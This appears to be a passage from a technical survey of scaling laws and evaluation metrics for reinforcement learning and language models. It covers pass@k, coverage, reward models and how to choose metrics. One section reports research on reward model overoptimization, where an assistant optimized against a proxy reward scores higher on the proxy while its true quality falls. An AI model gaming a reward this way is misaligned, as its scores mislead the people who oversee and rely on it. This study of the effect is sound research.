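Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, got around this by measuring performance in units of compute. Let f(C) be the best return that any model in a family reaches with compute C. The intrinsic performance of an agent with return R is then

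I = f⁻¹(R)

which is the least compute that any model in the family needs to do as well. Suppose the most efficient runs need 10 units of compute for a return of 5, 80 for a return of 10, 100 for 15 and 120 for 20. An oversized network that has used 200 units and reached 15 has an intrinsic performance of 100. For the most efficient runs, I equals C by definition, so the unevenness of the return disappears.

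Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance followed a law much like those for language models:

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (S₀/S)^b

Here N is the number of parameters, S is the number of game steps the agent learns from, and the other letters are constants. If we choose units so that C = NS, the best split of a fixed budget is the one that minimizes the right-hand side. Setting the derivative to zero gives

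a(N₀/N)^a = b(S₀/S)^b

The two terms therefore keep a constant ratio as compute grows, and the best model size is proportional to C^(b/(a+b)). Each term then shrinks as C^(−ab/(a+b)), and because I = C for efficient runs, β must equal ab/(a + b).

A developer can use this law to choose a model size, or to estimate how much more training a small network would need to match a larger one. The law cannot forecast a return that no run has yet reached. In the example, if the law predicts an intrinsic performance of 1,000 for a planned agent, the agent is expected to do as well as an efficient run with 1,000 units of compute. Nobody knows what such a run would score, because the curve f stops at 120.

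Performance in some games can be forecast because the game has a natural measure of it that scales smoothly. In CoinRun, where an agent either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell as I^(−0.40) in easy mode and I^(−0.48) in hard mode, so ten times the compute cuts the ratio by a factor of 2.5 or 3. Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact exponents, partly because they measured at different points of the same runs instead of tuning a separate run for each compute budget.

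In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) developed a way to forecast the performance of larger agents in single-player games using Elo ratings. They ran every trained agent on the same 1,024 levels, compared the agents in pairs, and counted the one with the higher return on each level as the winner. They calculated Elo ratings from these results, with a randomly acting agent set at zero. They then fitted a straight line to rating against log compute, using budgets of 10^15 to 10^17 operations, and trained much larger agents. The table compares the forecasts with the results for StarPilot and for Craftax, a harder game of exploration and combat.

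| Game | Forecast at 10^18 | Actual | Forecast at 10^19 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1,152 | 1,111 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 2,043 | 2,088 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

An error of 80 points at the largest budget amounts to predicting a 61% win rate between two evenly matched agents. Straight lines fitted to mean return did much worse, especially in Craftax. But the Craftax ratings may be starting to flatten. Among agents of the size the researchers' law recommended, the last tenfold increase in compute added 123 points, while the fitted line implies 224. In StarPilot, it added 210 points, compared with an expected 241.

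The smoother ratings also count a one-point win the same as a hundred-point win, so a rating forecast is of little use for predicting the score itself. Some irregularities remained even in the ratings. In Craftax, a larger network was ahead of a smaller one at 10^14 operations, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think that agents around the middle budget were learning to enter the dungeon and forgetting how to fight. Replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, and the smaller network got more practice for the same compute.

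### When the reward is a proxy

In a game, the score is what the player is supposed to maximize. An assistant's answers often have no such score, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores rise during training almost by construction, so a rise doesn't by itself show that the answers have improved.

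*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the difference between proxy and true scores without the expense of human judges. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the humans, and its "gold" score counted as the truth. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on its preferences between pairs of answers. The study then optimized against a proxy, either by training the assistant with reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

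They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. KL divergence is the average logarithm of how much more probable the new distribution makes its own answers. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

with different constants α and β for each method. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). After that, more optimization makes the answers worse.

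Gao and colleagues tried to fit the proxy's score in the same way but found no satisfactory formula. At high d, the score seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d. The table shows how the two scores diverge in an invented best-of-n example with α = 1, β = 0.25 and a proxy score of 1.1d.

| Answers sampled | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
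| about 150 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.75 |

The two scores diverge well before the peak, while both are still rising. Someone who saw only the proxy column would have no reason to stop at 150.

The best-of-n formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. Its constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, and larger proxies allowed higher gold scores. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss were equally robust, regardless of size or amount of data. This would make loss a useful guide to the reward model, even though it is no guide to the assistant. Making the assistant larger did not move the peak in gold score much. Comparing d across methods is misleading because reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n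 did to achieve the same improvement.

These results all come from a simulated judge, but the same curve shape has appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues varied this amount but found no explicit law.

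### Pass rate against reinforcement-learning compute

In mathematics and programming a computer can check the answers, so the reward is much closer to the real goal. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether the pass rate, the proportion of sampled answers that are right, grows predictably in this case. They fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 40% at 4,000 hours, 52% at 16,000 and 58% at 64,000.

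For the main test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. These extrapolations are short by the standards of pretraining, and each predicts the rest of a run already under way.

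The ceiling depends on the recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, while three repeats of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. Larger batches performed worse at first but ended higher, so a developer who compared recipes after a short trial could pick the wrong one. With small batches, the pass rate on held-out problems kept improving after scores on separate benchmarks had stalled, so even a direct measure of success on the training task can stop tracking success on similar tasks.

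*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both this kind of S-shaped curve and a straight line in log compute as approximations to how a model shifts between ways of solving a problem. How reliably the curves predicted later stages of training varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

### From pretraining loss to the result of reinforcement learning

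Khatri and colleagues' law starts from a given model, so it can't be used to predict how much a better-pretrained model would gain. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where they could repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play and used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding them only if every move was right.

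For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted the proportion of puzzles that a model solved at the first attempt. Most runs ended too early to reveal a ceiling, so the researchers replaced the S-curve with a straight line:

R = R_ref + B·(log₁₀C − log₁₀C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. The slope B rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Longer pretraining therefore gave the model a better start and also made it improve faster. Suppose one model scores 30% at the reference point and gains 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, while another with longer pretraining scores 36% and gains 8. After two tenfold increases, the gap between them grows from 6 points to 12.

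This supports using pretraining loss as a yardstick within limits, since all the chess models learned from the same kind of games and went through the same later stages. Outside chess, the researchers tested a language model with one billion parameters at checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Later checkpoints again scored higher and improved faster, but because the experiment used only one model size, it can't separate the effect of loss from the effect of the amount of text.

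When each model had 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning still helped the smallest model, but for larger ones the proportion of puzzles solved at least once barely changed and sometimes fell. More pretraining was often a better use of compute than reinforcement learning.

### Coverage

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

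pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. With large k, what matters is how many problems have a p that is not too tiny. Best-of-k sampling achieves this score only if something can reliably recognize a right answer. With a learned reward model, Gao and colleagues' problem returns.

The probability that a model puts on good answers is its coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile to make this precise:

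Cov_N = probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N

Here y is an answer to the question x, drawn from a reference distribution π such as the training data, and π̂ is the model. Cov_N is the share of reference answers to which the model assigns at most 1/N of their probability under π. The model will probably not produce these answers in N samples, so a low Cov_N is good.

Cross-entropy averages the logarithm of the same ratio, apart from a constant set by the data, and an average can hide the failures that matter. Take two models and a test where each problem has exactly one right answer:

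- Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine problems out of ten and one in a million on the tenth.
- Model B gives it a probability of 0.10 on every problem.

| | Joint loss | pass@1 | Cov₁₀₀ | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.39 | 89% | 10% | 90% |
| Model B | 2.30 | 10% | 0% | 99.997% |

Model A has a lower loss than Model B and does far better with one attempt. With 100 attempts, A still fails on a tenth of the problems, while B solves almost all of them.

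Loss does limit how large Cov_N can be. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most the KL divergence from the reference to the model, divided by ln(N/e). In this example the divergence equals the joint loss, so Cov₁₀₀ is at most 39% for model A and 64% for model B. Both bounds are correct, but model A has the higher Cov₁₀₀ despite its lower bound.

Rare answers widen the gap between cross-entropy and coverage. If one answer in 10,000 is of a type that never appeared in training, and the model gives it zero probability, the cross-entropy is infinite even though the model still covers 99.99% of answers. Longer answers have a similar effect, because the joint loss adds up over tokens. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to answer length, while coverage did not get worse.

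Training on loss should produce good coverage because making an answer N times too unlikely raises the model's loss on that answer by ln N. A model that did this on many training answers would not have the lowest total loss, so a model that minimizes the loss must cover most of them. Chen and colleagues use this argument to prove a bound on coverage that does not depend directly on answer length. The proof assumes that some available model matches the data exactly, and the result is useful for a task only if the data contain good answers to it.

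### When more training reduces pass@k

In Chen and colleagues' graph-task experiment, the divergence, and with it the loss, kept falling as training continued, but coverage could get worse. For small N, divergence and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well across checkpoints. For large N, coverage was the better predictor, and the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best one to sample from.

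Nobody can calculate Cov_N directly for ordinary text, because the true probabilities are unknown. Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament between checkpoints instead. A checkpoint's count against a rival is the number of held-out answers to which the rival assigns at least N times as much probability as the checkpoint does. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph task, this method selected better models for repeated sampling than the loss did.

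Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train models on worked solutions, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and pass on the one that scores best. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice by training hundreds of models, using over a million GPU-hours. More passes through the same solutions often kept raising the score measured after fine-tuning, while the final score after reinforcement learning levelled off or fell. Similarly, training only on short solutions raised scores quickly at first but led to a worse final result than training on a random selection.

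The researchers looked for better predictors among measures available before reinforcement learning. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and final accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
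| Choice of solutions | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of solutions | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is a good predictor of performance after reinforcement learning. It rises when a model trains on the same solutions too many times, even as benchmark accuracy improves, so it can reveal overtraining that accuracy misses. It can't be used to choose between datasets, because each has its own kind of held-out text. Pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts, works for both detecting overtraining and choosing datasets. That makes sense if reinforcement learning mainly turns occasional successes into regular ones, since a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

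Measuring pass@64 takes many samples. Kang and colleagues drew n = 256 answers per problem and used the standard estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where c is the number of right answers and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One right answer in 256 gives a pass@64 of 25%, and four give 69%, so the measure responds strongly to problems that pass@1 almost ignores.

The results cover only mathematics and one reinforcement-learning algorithm. A third model family, Qwen3, reached similar final scores regardless of how it was fine-tuned, so there was little variation for any measure to predict.

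### What reinforcement learning does to coverage

Reinforcement learning can improve accuracy while reducing coverage. Suppose it raises the success rate from 30% to 60% on nine-tenths of a benchmark's problems and lowers it from 1% to 0.01% on the rest. Accuracy (pass@1) doubles from 27% to 54%, but coverage (pass@1024) falls from nearly 100% to 91%.

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen and Gemma models before and after training on mathematics problems and found this pattern often, especially in mathematics. BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved, was an exception. Training raised the Qwen model's pass@1 on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The Gemma model's pass@1024 also rose on that task, although its pass@1 fell. Coverage can therefore rise or fall when accuracy improves.

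To see what had changed, they sorted the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions by method, using 16 solutions per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method absent from the 16 earlier solutions to the same question. The original model could probably have produced some of these methods with more samples, since a method it uses in 1% of attempts would be missing from 16 samples about 85% of the time.

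## Choosing a metric before fitting a scaling law

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt per problem but lower it when it gets a thousand. A scaling law could fit either score accurately and still mislead someone who needs the other, so researchers should choose a metric before choosing a formula. The process has six steps, from defining success to deciding when to discard the fit.

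### 1. Define success and name what will grow

A definition of success should specify the task, the number of attempts and how the model produces an answer. For example, a delivery company might want routes within 5% of the shortest, for up to 200 stops, from a single attempt. The developer should also state which variable will grow, such as model size, training data, training time or problem size, because a metric can track success as one of these grows but not as another does.

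The number of attempts alone can change which model is best. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where the models got 1.7% to 3.0% of single attempts right. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking by average accuracy agreed fairly well with the ranking by pass@5 (τ = 0.62), the chance that at least one of five attempts is right, but hardly at all with the ranking by pass@50 (τ = 0.05). On AIME, a mathematics competition, the order of seven other models stayed the same up to 50 attempts.

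### 2. List the candidate metrics

A good proxy for task performance has a known best value and means the same thing on large problems as on small ones, but few metrics have both properties.

| Metric | What it rewards | Best and worst values | Meaning as problems grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimality | Lower cost, in the task's own units | 0; usually no fixed worst value | Grows with total cost even if the relative error stays the same |
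| Relative gap | Lower cost as a share of the best cost | 0; usually no fixed worst value | Stays comparable unless the best cost is near zero |
| Joint loss | Probability of a whole reference solution | 0 if only one solution is right, higher if several are; no worst value | Rises with the number of steps |
| Loss on correct answers, per byte | Probability of the right answer's text | Floor depends on how many wordings are valid; no worst value | Hides the number of steps |
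| Probability margin | The right answer's probability minus that of the strongest wrong one | 1; −1 | Shrinks towards 0 for long answers and depends on the wrong options |
| Edit distance | Answers that need few corrections | 0; about the length of the longer text | Grows with answer length unless divided by it |
| Log pass rate | Proportional gains in the chance of success | 0; minus infinity | Still measures the chance of success, but needs more samples as success gets rarer |

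A metric's scores may not reflect what the user values. A one-digit error gives a small edit distance, but it can turn a payment of 1,000 into one of 9,000. With log pass rate, improving from 1% to 2% on one problem counts as much as improving from 40% to 80% on another. Two problems with pass rates of 1% and 64% have the same average log pass rate as two problems at 8% each, although the plain averages are 32.5% and 8%. A forecast of the average log pass rate therefore can't be converted into a forecast of the average pass rate unless the problems are similarly difficult.

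Sometimes researchers can design a metric that keeps its meaning as problems grow. Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States*, trained transformers to approximate the lowest-energy state of a grid of interacting quantum spins. For most such grids nobody knows the exact answer, so suboptimality is unavailable. They used

V-score = N × (variance of the energy)/(average energy)²

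where N is the number of sites in the grid. The exact lowest-energy state has a definite energy, so its variance is zero. For approximations of equal quality, the variance and the average energy both grow roughly in proportion to N, and the factor N in front makes the growth cancel. The metric isn't perfect, because states of higher energy can also have zero variance, so a score of zero would not prove that the network had found the right state.

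On grids of 144 to 400 sites, the V-score fell as a power law in training compute. Increasing compute tenfold reduced the score by a factor of almost 20 in the easiest of four physical systems and by a factor of 2.5 in the hardest. A network of a given depth reached about the same score on every grid size, although training it took more compute on larger grids. Within this range, experiments on small grids could therefore predict a network's accuracy on large ones.

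### 3. Check the rankings along each axis separately

Suppose three routing models each solve problems of three sizes. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the average loss per step in nats, followed by the relative gap in tour length.

| Model | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30; 2.0% | 0.20; 5.0% | 0.14; 11.0% |
| Medium | 0.26; 1.2% | 0.17; 3.5% | 0.12; 7.0% |
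| Large | 0.22; 0.6% | 0.15; 2.2% | 0.11; 4.5% |

In every column, the model with the lower loss finds shorter tours. In every row, the loss falls from left to right while the tours get worse, as in the salesman experiments. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, makes this explicit. For n results without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a result's rank by the metric and its rank by the relative gap. The joint loss is the loss per step times the number of cities.

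| Comparison | Loss per step | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three models at one size | +1 at every size | +1 at every size |
| Three sizes for one model | −1 for every model | +1 for every model |
| All nine results together | −0.72 | +0.98 |

Across all nine results, Σd² is 206 for the loss per step, which gives a correlation of −0.72, and 2 for the joint loss. Someone who calculated only the pooled correlation might discard the loss per step, even though it ranks models perfectly at a fixed problem size. Testing only 20-city problems might lead them to trust it too far. A straight line through the small and large models at 20 cities predicts an impossible gap of −0.8% at a loss of 0.14, where the small model's actual gap is 11%.

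The joint loss looks much better, but partly because it puts the three problem sizes in the right order, which the number of cities alone would also do. Comparing a weak model on small problems with a strong one on large problems is a more informative test of a metric, and the joint loss's only error is in such a comparison. It ranks the small model at 50 cities ahead of the large model at 100, although the large model's gap is smaller.

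Three models are also too few to test a metric reliably, since a useless one would rank them correctly one time in six. With five models, the chance is one in 120. Checkpoints from a single run do not solve this, because they differ in training time, which is a separate variable. In the chemical models that Sagawa and Kojima studied, loss kept falling after task performance had peaked.

A metric that works within one model family may fail across several families. Van Adrichem and colleagues also ranked their weak models by loss on reference solutions. This ranking agreed modestly with true accuracy on AIME (τ = 0.33) and not at all on Humanity's Last Exam (τ = −0.05).

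For many developers, the most important choice is the training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how often results from small models identify which of two text collections is better for the largest model. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of correct choices over all 300 pairs of collections, and guessing would give 50%. When the collections were compared by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, models with 150 million parameters gave a decision accuracy of about 80%, using about 2% of the compute of the largest models.

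Magnusson and colleagues also tested which metric to use in the small runs. In very small runs, the probability of the correct answer was at least as good a guide as accuracy, and often better. So was the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong. This is surprising because the total doesn't measure whether a model prefers the right answer to the wrong ones, which it must do to be accurate. The researchers suggest that a high total shows that the training data covered the subject of the test. The probability margin and the right answer's share of the total behaved much more like accuracy.

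As the small runs approached the size of the target model, accuracy and the metrics that penalize wrong answers became better proxies than the plain probabilities. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiments, and developers should test it at the sizes they can run. How well small models predict results also depends on the benchmark. They predicted the results on ARC-Easy well, but on BoolQ the only models that picked the better dataset more reliably than guessing were partly trained versions of the largest ones.

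### 4. Measure the noise

A metric can rank models correctly on average and still be too noisy for choosing between two of them. *Signal and Noise* describes a cheap way to check this:

signal = (highest score − lowest score)/mean score

noise = (standard deviation of a model's last few checkpoints)/mean score

The signal is the range of scores across a group of models trained with similar compute. If their scores range from 40% to 46% and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 12. Two models whose true scores differ by 1 point would appear in the wrong order about 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the ratio is 3 and the order is wrong 36% of the time.

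Measuring noise from the last checkpoints requires no extra training, but it could miss differences between separate runs. To check, the researchers trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that were noisy between these runs were also noisy between checkpoints, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86.

In experiments with the DataDecide models, the correlation between a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio and its decision accuracy was 0.79. Signal alone and noise alone predicted decision accuracy poorly. The 0.79 is probably a little optimistic, because the measure of spread was chosen from about 20 candidates for giving the highest correlation. In forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a benchmark's noise and its forecast error was 0.65. Noise therefore accounts for less than half of the variation in forecast error,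 and the rest must come from other causes, such as fitting the wrong formula.

Replacing the standard score with bits per byte on the correct answer usually raised the ratio. The table shows this change for models with one billion parameters and the decision accuracy of models with 150 million. MBPP is a set of short programming problems.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
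|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

Bits per byte gave better decisions on 90% of the 30 benchmarks and smaller forecast errors on 73%. There were large exceptions, such as SQuAD, a reading test on which the forecast error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. A higher signal-to-noise ratio therefore does not guarantee a better forecast.

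Averaging is another remedy. When the researchers averaged each model's last few checkpoints, decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging over separate runs can help much more. Van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts with their strongest kind of hint were off by an average of 10.2 points when they used only the original run for each compute budget, and by 3.3 points when they used several seeds for most budgets.

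Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark is riskier because it changes what the benchmark covers. In *Signal and Noise*, ten of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. About seven of the 57 subjects would fall in both groups by chance, so a low ratio is only weak evidence of labelling errors.

Engineers face the same problem when they test many small changes to a recommendation model. Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, used scaled-down training runs to predict the effect of changes to two of Meta's models, which estimate how likely a user is to click on or act on an item. Their metric was normalized entropy, the model's cross-entropy divided by that of a baseline that predicts the average rate for everyone. Dividing by this baseline makes tasks with different click rates comparable. For example,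 a loss of 0.09 at a click rate of 2% and a loss of 0.30 at 10% are both about 8% below the baseline.

To measure noise, Wesanekar and colleagues trained the unchanged model several times and treated any difference smaller than the variation between those runs as indistinguishable from chance. The scaled-down runs for the simpler model used 88% less compute. Six of the 14 test changes had a full-scale effect above the noise level, and the small runs ranked those six perfectly. Over all 14, the rank correlation was 0.76. A developer would not have known beforehand which six changes to trust, because the researchers identified them from the full-scale results.

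The other model took about 35 times as much compute to run, and its scaled-down version used 79% less compute. On seven test changes, the small runs' errors in predicting clicks averaged about twice the noise level. Extrapolating each learning curve using curves from past experiments brought the average error below the noise level and gave a rank correlation of 0.71. The proxy metric in these runs was the same one the engineers wanted to improve at full scale. But that metric is a form of cross-entropy, and the experiment did not test whether users were happier with the recommendations.

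### 5. Predict larger runs that the fit has not seen

A formula can fit every point closely and still extrapolate badly, so a developer should compare candidate formulas by how well they predict large runs left out of the fit. Refitting the formulas to smaller and smaller runs shows how far each one extrapolates accurately.

OpenAI made one of the first public forecasts of this kind for a task score. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used

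average of −log(pass rate) = a·C^(−b)

and registered its forecasts before GPT-4 had finished training. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Those for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

This is good evidence because the forecasts were registered in advance, so nobody could choose the formula after seeing the result. Grouping the problems also put those with similar pass rates together, which makes an average of logarithms easier to interpret. But the method requires every problem to have a measurable pass rate in several small models, so it can't be used on problems that only a much larger model can solve.

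Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, extended the idea to repeated attempts. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems each from GSM8K and a harder mathematics benchmark. For each number of attempts k, they fitted

−log(pass@k) = E + A/C^α

with separate constants. Unlike OpenAI, they took the logarithm after averaging over problems, so one unsolved problem does not make the result infinite.

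On GSM8K, they predicted the largest model's result from models that used progressively less compute. For k = 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the factor was about 30. The error for 1 and 100 attempts then levelled off at about 10% of −log(pass@k). If the true pass rate is 2%, that means a forecast between 1.4% and 3.0%.

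They also tried a formula with separate terms for parameters and training tokens. It fit the existing results more closely but did not predict the largest model much better. Its floor implies that unlimited scale would raise the GSM8K pass rate with one attempt per problem to only about 2%, while the compute formula's floor implies about 14%. These estimates can't both be right, so neither should be treated as a real limit.

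A third formula used the average probability that a model gave to reference solutions. Its constants stabilized even when the fit included only models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. This makes it promising for long forecasts, although its error was similar to that of the other two formulas. It also requires the large model's own probability for the reference solutions, which a developer would have to forecast before training that model. Any error in that forecast would carry over to the predicted pass rate.

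Extrapolating to more attempts needs its own test. As *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the standard estimate of pass@k requires at least k samples per problem, so larger values need a model of how success grows. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives a theorem about this growth, adapted from earlier work. If the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, then for large k

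1 − pass@k ∝ k^(−b)

With b = 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts cuts failures to a tenth. If very few problems have success rates near zero, failures fall faster than any power of k. How fast failures fall therefore depends on the hardest problems, whose success rates are also the most difficult to measure. If the model can never solve some of these problems, they will remain failures however many attempts it gets.

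A forecast also needs an interval, especially when the decision depends on a small difference. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) give an example where a single small run was misleading. They trained a Llama model to predict the next film a user would rate. Adding film genres to the prompt made the recommendations worse when they used a small part of the training data, but better when they used all of it.

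Their remedy is to train at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale, fit a power law to the losses, and calculate the probability that the change will help at full scale. They accept a change if there is more than a 90% chance that it reduces the loss by over 1%. If model size and data shrink together, the compute for a run is proportional to the square of its scale, so the five runs together take 55% of the compute of a full one. In the genre example only the data shrank, so five runs would take one and a half times as much compute as testing the change at full scale.

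The method gave sensible probabilities for changes to three kinds of recommendation model. However, Chen and colleagues' interval formula covers only uncertainty about the fitted curve. A single full-scale run also varies randomly, so an interval for its result should be wider. Their power law also has no loss floor, which may not matter when extrapolating from half scale but could matter a lot over a longer range.

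Fitting a curve does not always beat a single small experiment. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets with one size of model. In principle, a curve can reveal that one dataset will overtake another, which a single size can't. But several small models give noisy estimates of the slope, and this noise can cause more wrong choices than missing the crossovers would. Chen and colleagues trained at up to half of full scale, where estimating a crossover is much easier.

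### 6. Stop trusting the fit when the recipe or regime changes

A successful test of a scaling law supports it only under the conditions tested. Rende and colleagues fitted their power laws to networks with two to eight layers, then trained networks with up to 20. Beyond 12 layers, the V-score stopped following the power law and began to level off. Using 25% more random samples at each training step did not prevent this, so they suspect that the training method fails to find good solutions for very deep networks.

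A version of the network with finer input patches and built-in symmetry reached a lower score than the plain network. According to the power law, the plain network would need about 40 layers to match that score, which is far outside the range where the law holds. Rende and colleagues therefore recommend building in the symmetry instead of relying on depth. Their power laws describe good runs rather than typical ones, because they trained each configuration with three seeds, discarded the worst result and reported the best.

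In Chen and colleagues' recommendation experiments, a power law described nearly every change but failed when they added film genres to the prompts of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The longer prompts may have been too much for such a small model. Adding genres helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but harmed a larger Qwen model, so even a well-tested conclusion may not carry over to another model family.

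Whether small runs rank changes correctly also depends on how the model is made smaller. Wesanekar and colleagues tested their method on public advertising data, using four published models and ten test changes. These models store a vector for each input category in large tables. For one model, halving the number of rows in the tables largely preserved the order of the changes (ρ = 0.94), but halving the length of the vectors did not (ρ = 0.12). Doing both gave a correlation of −0.49, so the small runs tended to favour the worse changes. In another model, the average error was well within the noise level, but the rank correlation was only 0.01. A developer should therefore test both error and ranking on past changes whose full-scale effects are known, and repeat this for each new architecture.

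The formula is probably wrong if the newest and largest runs all fall on the same side of the curve and the errors are growing, even if each error is still small. A new training mixture, tokenizer, sampling method or range of problem sizes requires new test runs before anyone reuses the old constants.

### Choosing a metric because it fits

Someone who searches for a metric that gives a smooth curve can usually find one. The number of tokens a model has seen rises smoothly during training, but it does not measure how well the model solves problems. With enough candidates, some useless metrics will also pass a ranking test by luck. Out of 20, about three would put three models in the right order. The final test should therefore use runs that played no part in choosing the metric.

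Raising k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, can also improve the fit, but it changes what is being predicted. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, increasing k removed the floor from the scaling law and made the curve steeper. That is useful if the model will really have 100 attempts and a checker to pick the right answer, but not if the user will see only one answer. The gains from bits per byte in *Signal and Noise* have the same problem. Decision accuracy in that paper ranks the small and large models by the same metric, so the rise from 46% to 77% on GSM8K shows that the small models' bits per byte can predict how the large models rank on bits per byte, not which large models will solve more problems.

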